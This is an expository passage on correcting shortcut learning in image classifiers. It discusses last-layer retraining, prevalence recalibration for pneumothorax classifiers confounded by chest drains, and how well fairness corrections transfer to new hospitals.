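On CelebA, the retrained classifier did better if the original network had been trained without photographs of blond men. A network represents the exceptions it was trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the old exceptions works less well on new patients or photographs. On Waterbirds, leaving the exceptions out made no real difference. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) takes the same precaution by training the features and the classifier on separate parts of the data.

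Last-layer retraining has also had mixed results on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied it to photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). Nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch beside them, so the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images for the balanced retraining set and the test set.

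| Accuracy | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |

The rise from 64.4% to 85.8%, which they present as an improvement on the worst group, probably occurred just because the balanced set made the classifier more likely to predict cancer. Malignant lesions had made up only 12% of the training set. The same change would also explain the extra false alarms among benign lesions without a patch. The patch can hardly explain why the standard network missed a third of malignant lesions, since the network did equally well on those with and without a patch.

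They found that some of the network's features responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can keep or drop such a feature, but it can't separate the two signals in it.

### Recalibrating patients with and without drains

The most direct medical test adjusts only the network's output scores and leaves the network itself unchanged. Kina and Petersen tried this with pneumothorax and chest drains in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026). In their CheXpert training set of 2,307 images, 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and 25% of those without a pneumothorax did. A standard DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.995 on aligned test images and 0.23 on exceptions. After the adjustment, both AUCs were 0.73.

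The adjustment rests on how standard training treats prevalence. If pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains, a well-calibrated classifier will give those patients higher probabilities for the same appearance of the lung. Kina and Petersen convert every score to what it would be if the disease were equally common in both groups. For a patient in group g with score r,

adjusted score = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g))(1 − r)],

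where π_g is the prevalence in that group and π* is the common prevalence.

Suppose pneumothorax is present in 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without, and π* is 50%. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.60 gets

(0.667 × 0.60) / (0.667 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.33.

An undrained patient with a score of 0.40 gets

(2 × 0.40) / (2 × 0.40 + 0.667 × 0.60) = 0.67.

The patient without a drain now ranks first. A network's raw scores are seldom well calibrated, so in practice the researchers fitted a separate calibration curve for each drain group on validation images, weighting the diagnoses equally.

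This kind of correction keeps the order of patients within each drain group, as long as the curves rise steadily. It can't add information about the lung, so that information must already have been in the final score. That information didn't show in the AUC of 0.23 because the test only compares undrained patients who have a pneumothorax with drained patients who don't.

A short calculation suggests that a classifier can reach such extreme scores without memorisation. The calculation assumes that the lung alone separates patients with an AUC of 0.73, and that its evidence, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed with equal spread in both diagnoses. The average gap between a diseased and a healthy patient is then 0.75, and the difference between two random patients has a standard deviation of 1.23. A calibrated classifier adds 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds of a patient with a drain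 relative to one without. The gap becomes 2.95 for aligned pairs and −1.45 for exceptions, which gives AUCs of 0.99 and 0.12. The DenseNet's scores of 0.995 and 0.23 are similar, so much of its apparent failure may be correct use of a link that held in training.

The exact figures are uncertain because each test set had only 100 images, spread evenly over the four combinations of disease and drain. Each AUC apparently compares 25 diseased patients with 25 healthy ones, which gives an AUC of 0.73 a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87. Another network labelled the drains, and the researchers kept only the images it labelled with high confidence, which probably favoured conspicuous drains. But the rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is too large for the small sample to explain, and the researchers found a similar effect on SIIM-ACR, a pneumothorax dataset from the same hospital as ChestX-ray14, where the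 AUC on exceptions rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

They also trained small classifiers on fixed features from two large pretrained models. With one of the models, MedSigLIP, recalibration raised the AUC on exceptions from 0.57 to 0.87 and lowered it on aligned images from 0.89 to 0.76. The exceptions now had the higher AUC, so the correction may have gone too far and made a drain count as evidence against pneumothorax. Alternatively, untreated cases might be easier to recognise than treated ones.

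The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Wrongly recording a drain for the undrained patient in the example would lower the adjusted score from 0.67 to 0.18. The adjusted score is also no longer the patient's actual chance of having a pneumothorax, because the method is designed to remove the effect of the difference in prevalence.

### Whether the disease was unlearned or outweighed

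Retraining the last layer and recalibrating the scores both show that a network can rely heavily on a shortcut and still have learned a good deal about the core feature. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a network that memorises the exceptions does not learn the core feature.

The conflict is smaller for the experiments behind that claim. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment on model size, the features were fixed and only the weights on them changed, so the core feature was always available, but the large models gave it too little weight. The minimum-norm argument likewise explains why a model that can memorise exceptions puts a larger weight on the shortcut, but not whether a deep network will learn the core feature. In these cases, memorising is better described as letting the shortcut outweigh the core feature than as preventing the core feature from being learned.

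Kina and Petersen's experiment is also a mild test of the account. A quarter of their training images were exceptions, far more than in the settings where memorisation theory predicts the most harm, and they did not report how well the network fitted those exceptions. They also did not train a comparison network on data without the drain link. The AUC of 0.73 shows that the network learned something about collapsed lungs, but a network trained without the shortcut might have learned more. Last-layer retraining had succeeded on photographs, but in the same study it left the AUC on CheXpert exceptions at 0.45, well below the recalibrated score.

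### Corrections at new hospitals

A correction that works at the training hospital may not work elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four findings, four patient attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. The methods included group DRO, resampling and adversarial training. The researchers then tested the networks on chest X-rays from other archives.

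One study measured fairness as the difference in error rates between groups, such as how much more often a network missed disease in one age group than in another. Under standard training, the gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute such as age more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five reported examples. Several corrections nearly closed the gaps at the training hospital with little loss of AUC.

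Networks with a higher AUC at the training hospital also tended to have a higher AUC at other hospitals, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. The correlation between a network's fairness at the training hospital and at new ones was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3. Networks that encoded less about the attribute were often the fairest at new hospitals.

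Some of this is to be expected, because equalising a network's behaviour across groups at one hospital relies on that hospital's prevalences, labels and images, all of which may differ at the next. Fairness gaps also have causes other than shortcuts, so these results don't show directly how often a shortcut returns. For drains, nobody appears to have tested whether a recalibration fitted at one hospital works at another.

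The corrections had a drawback even at the training hospital. Among networks that predict whether an X-ray is free of findings, those with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age). If prevalence differs between groups, then except in special cases a classifier can't be calibrated within each group and also have the same average score for diseased patients in every group and the same average score for healthy patients in every group. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, an earlier version of this work, asks whether removing such shortcuts is beneficial.

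### What a developer must know beforehand

The methods differ in which images need a label for the shortcut as well as for the disease:

| Method | Training images | Validation or held-out images | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding, reweighting, group DRO | All | Yes, to choose the settings | No |
| Adversarial and disentangling methods | All | Not necessarily | No |
| Just Train Twice | None | Yes | No |
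| Last-layer retraining | None | Yes, with enough exceptions to balance the groups | No |
| Recalibration by drain group | None | Yes | Yes |

Correcting a shortcut can require few labels. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 images, without losing worst-group accuracy, but at a twentieth, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. Someone must also identify the shortcut first. Correcting a pneumothorax classifier for drains does not correct it for ECG wires or the hospital's scanner. In the early COVID-19 collections, each diagnosis came from its own source, so there were no exceptions to this pattern to label.

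Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under conditions closer to medical practice, with little data and the shortcut as strong in the validation set as in the training set. The validation sets contained so few exceptions to the shortcut that they were unreliable for choosing settings. An automatic tool that groups images by their heatmaps, which could have replaced manual labels, worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The most consistent method they tested was also the only one that didn't need group labels. It adds edited versions of the training images, each changed just enough to reverse the network's decision, to break the link between the shortcut and the label.
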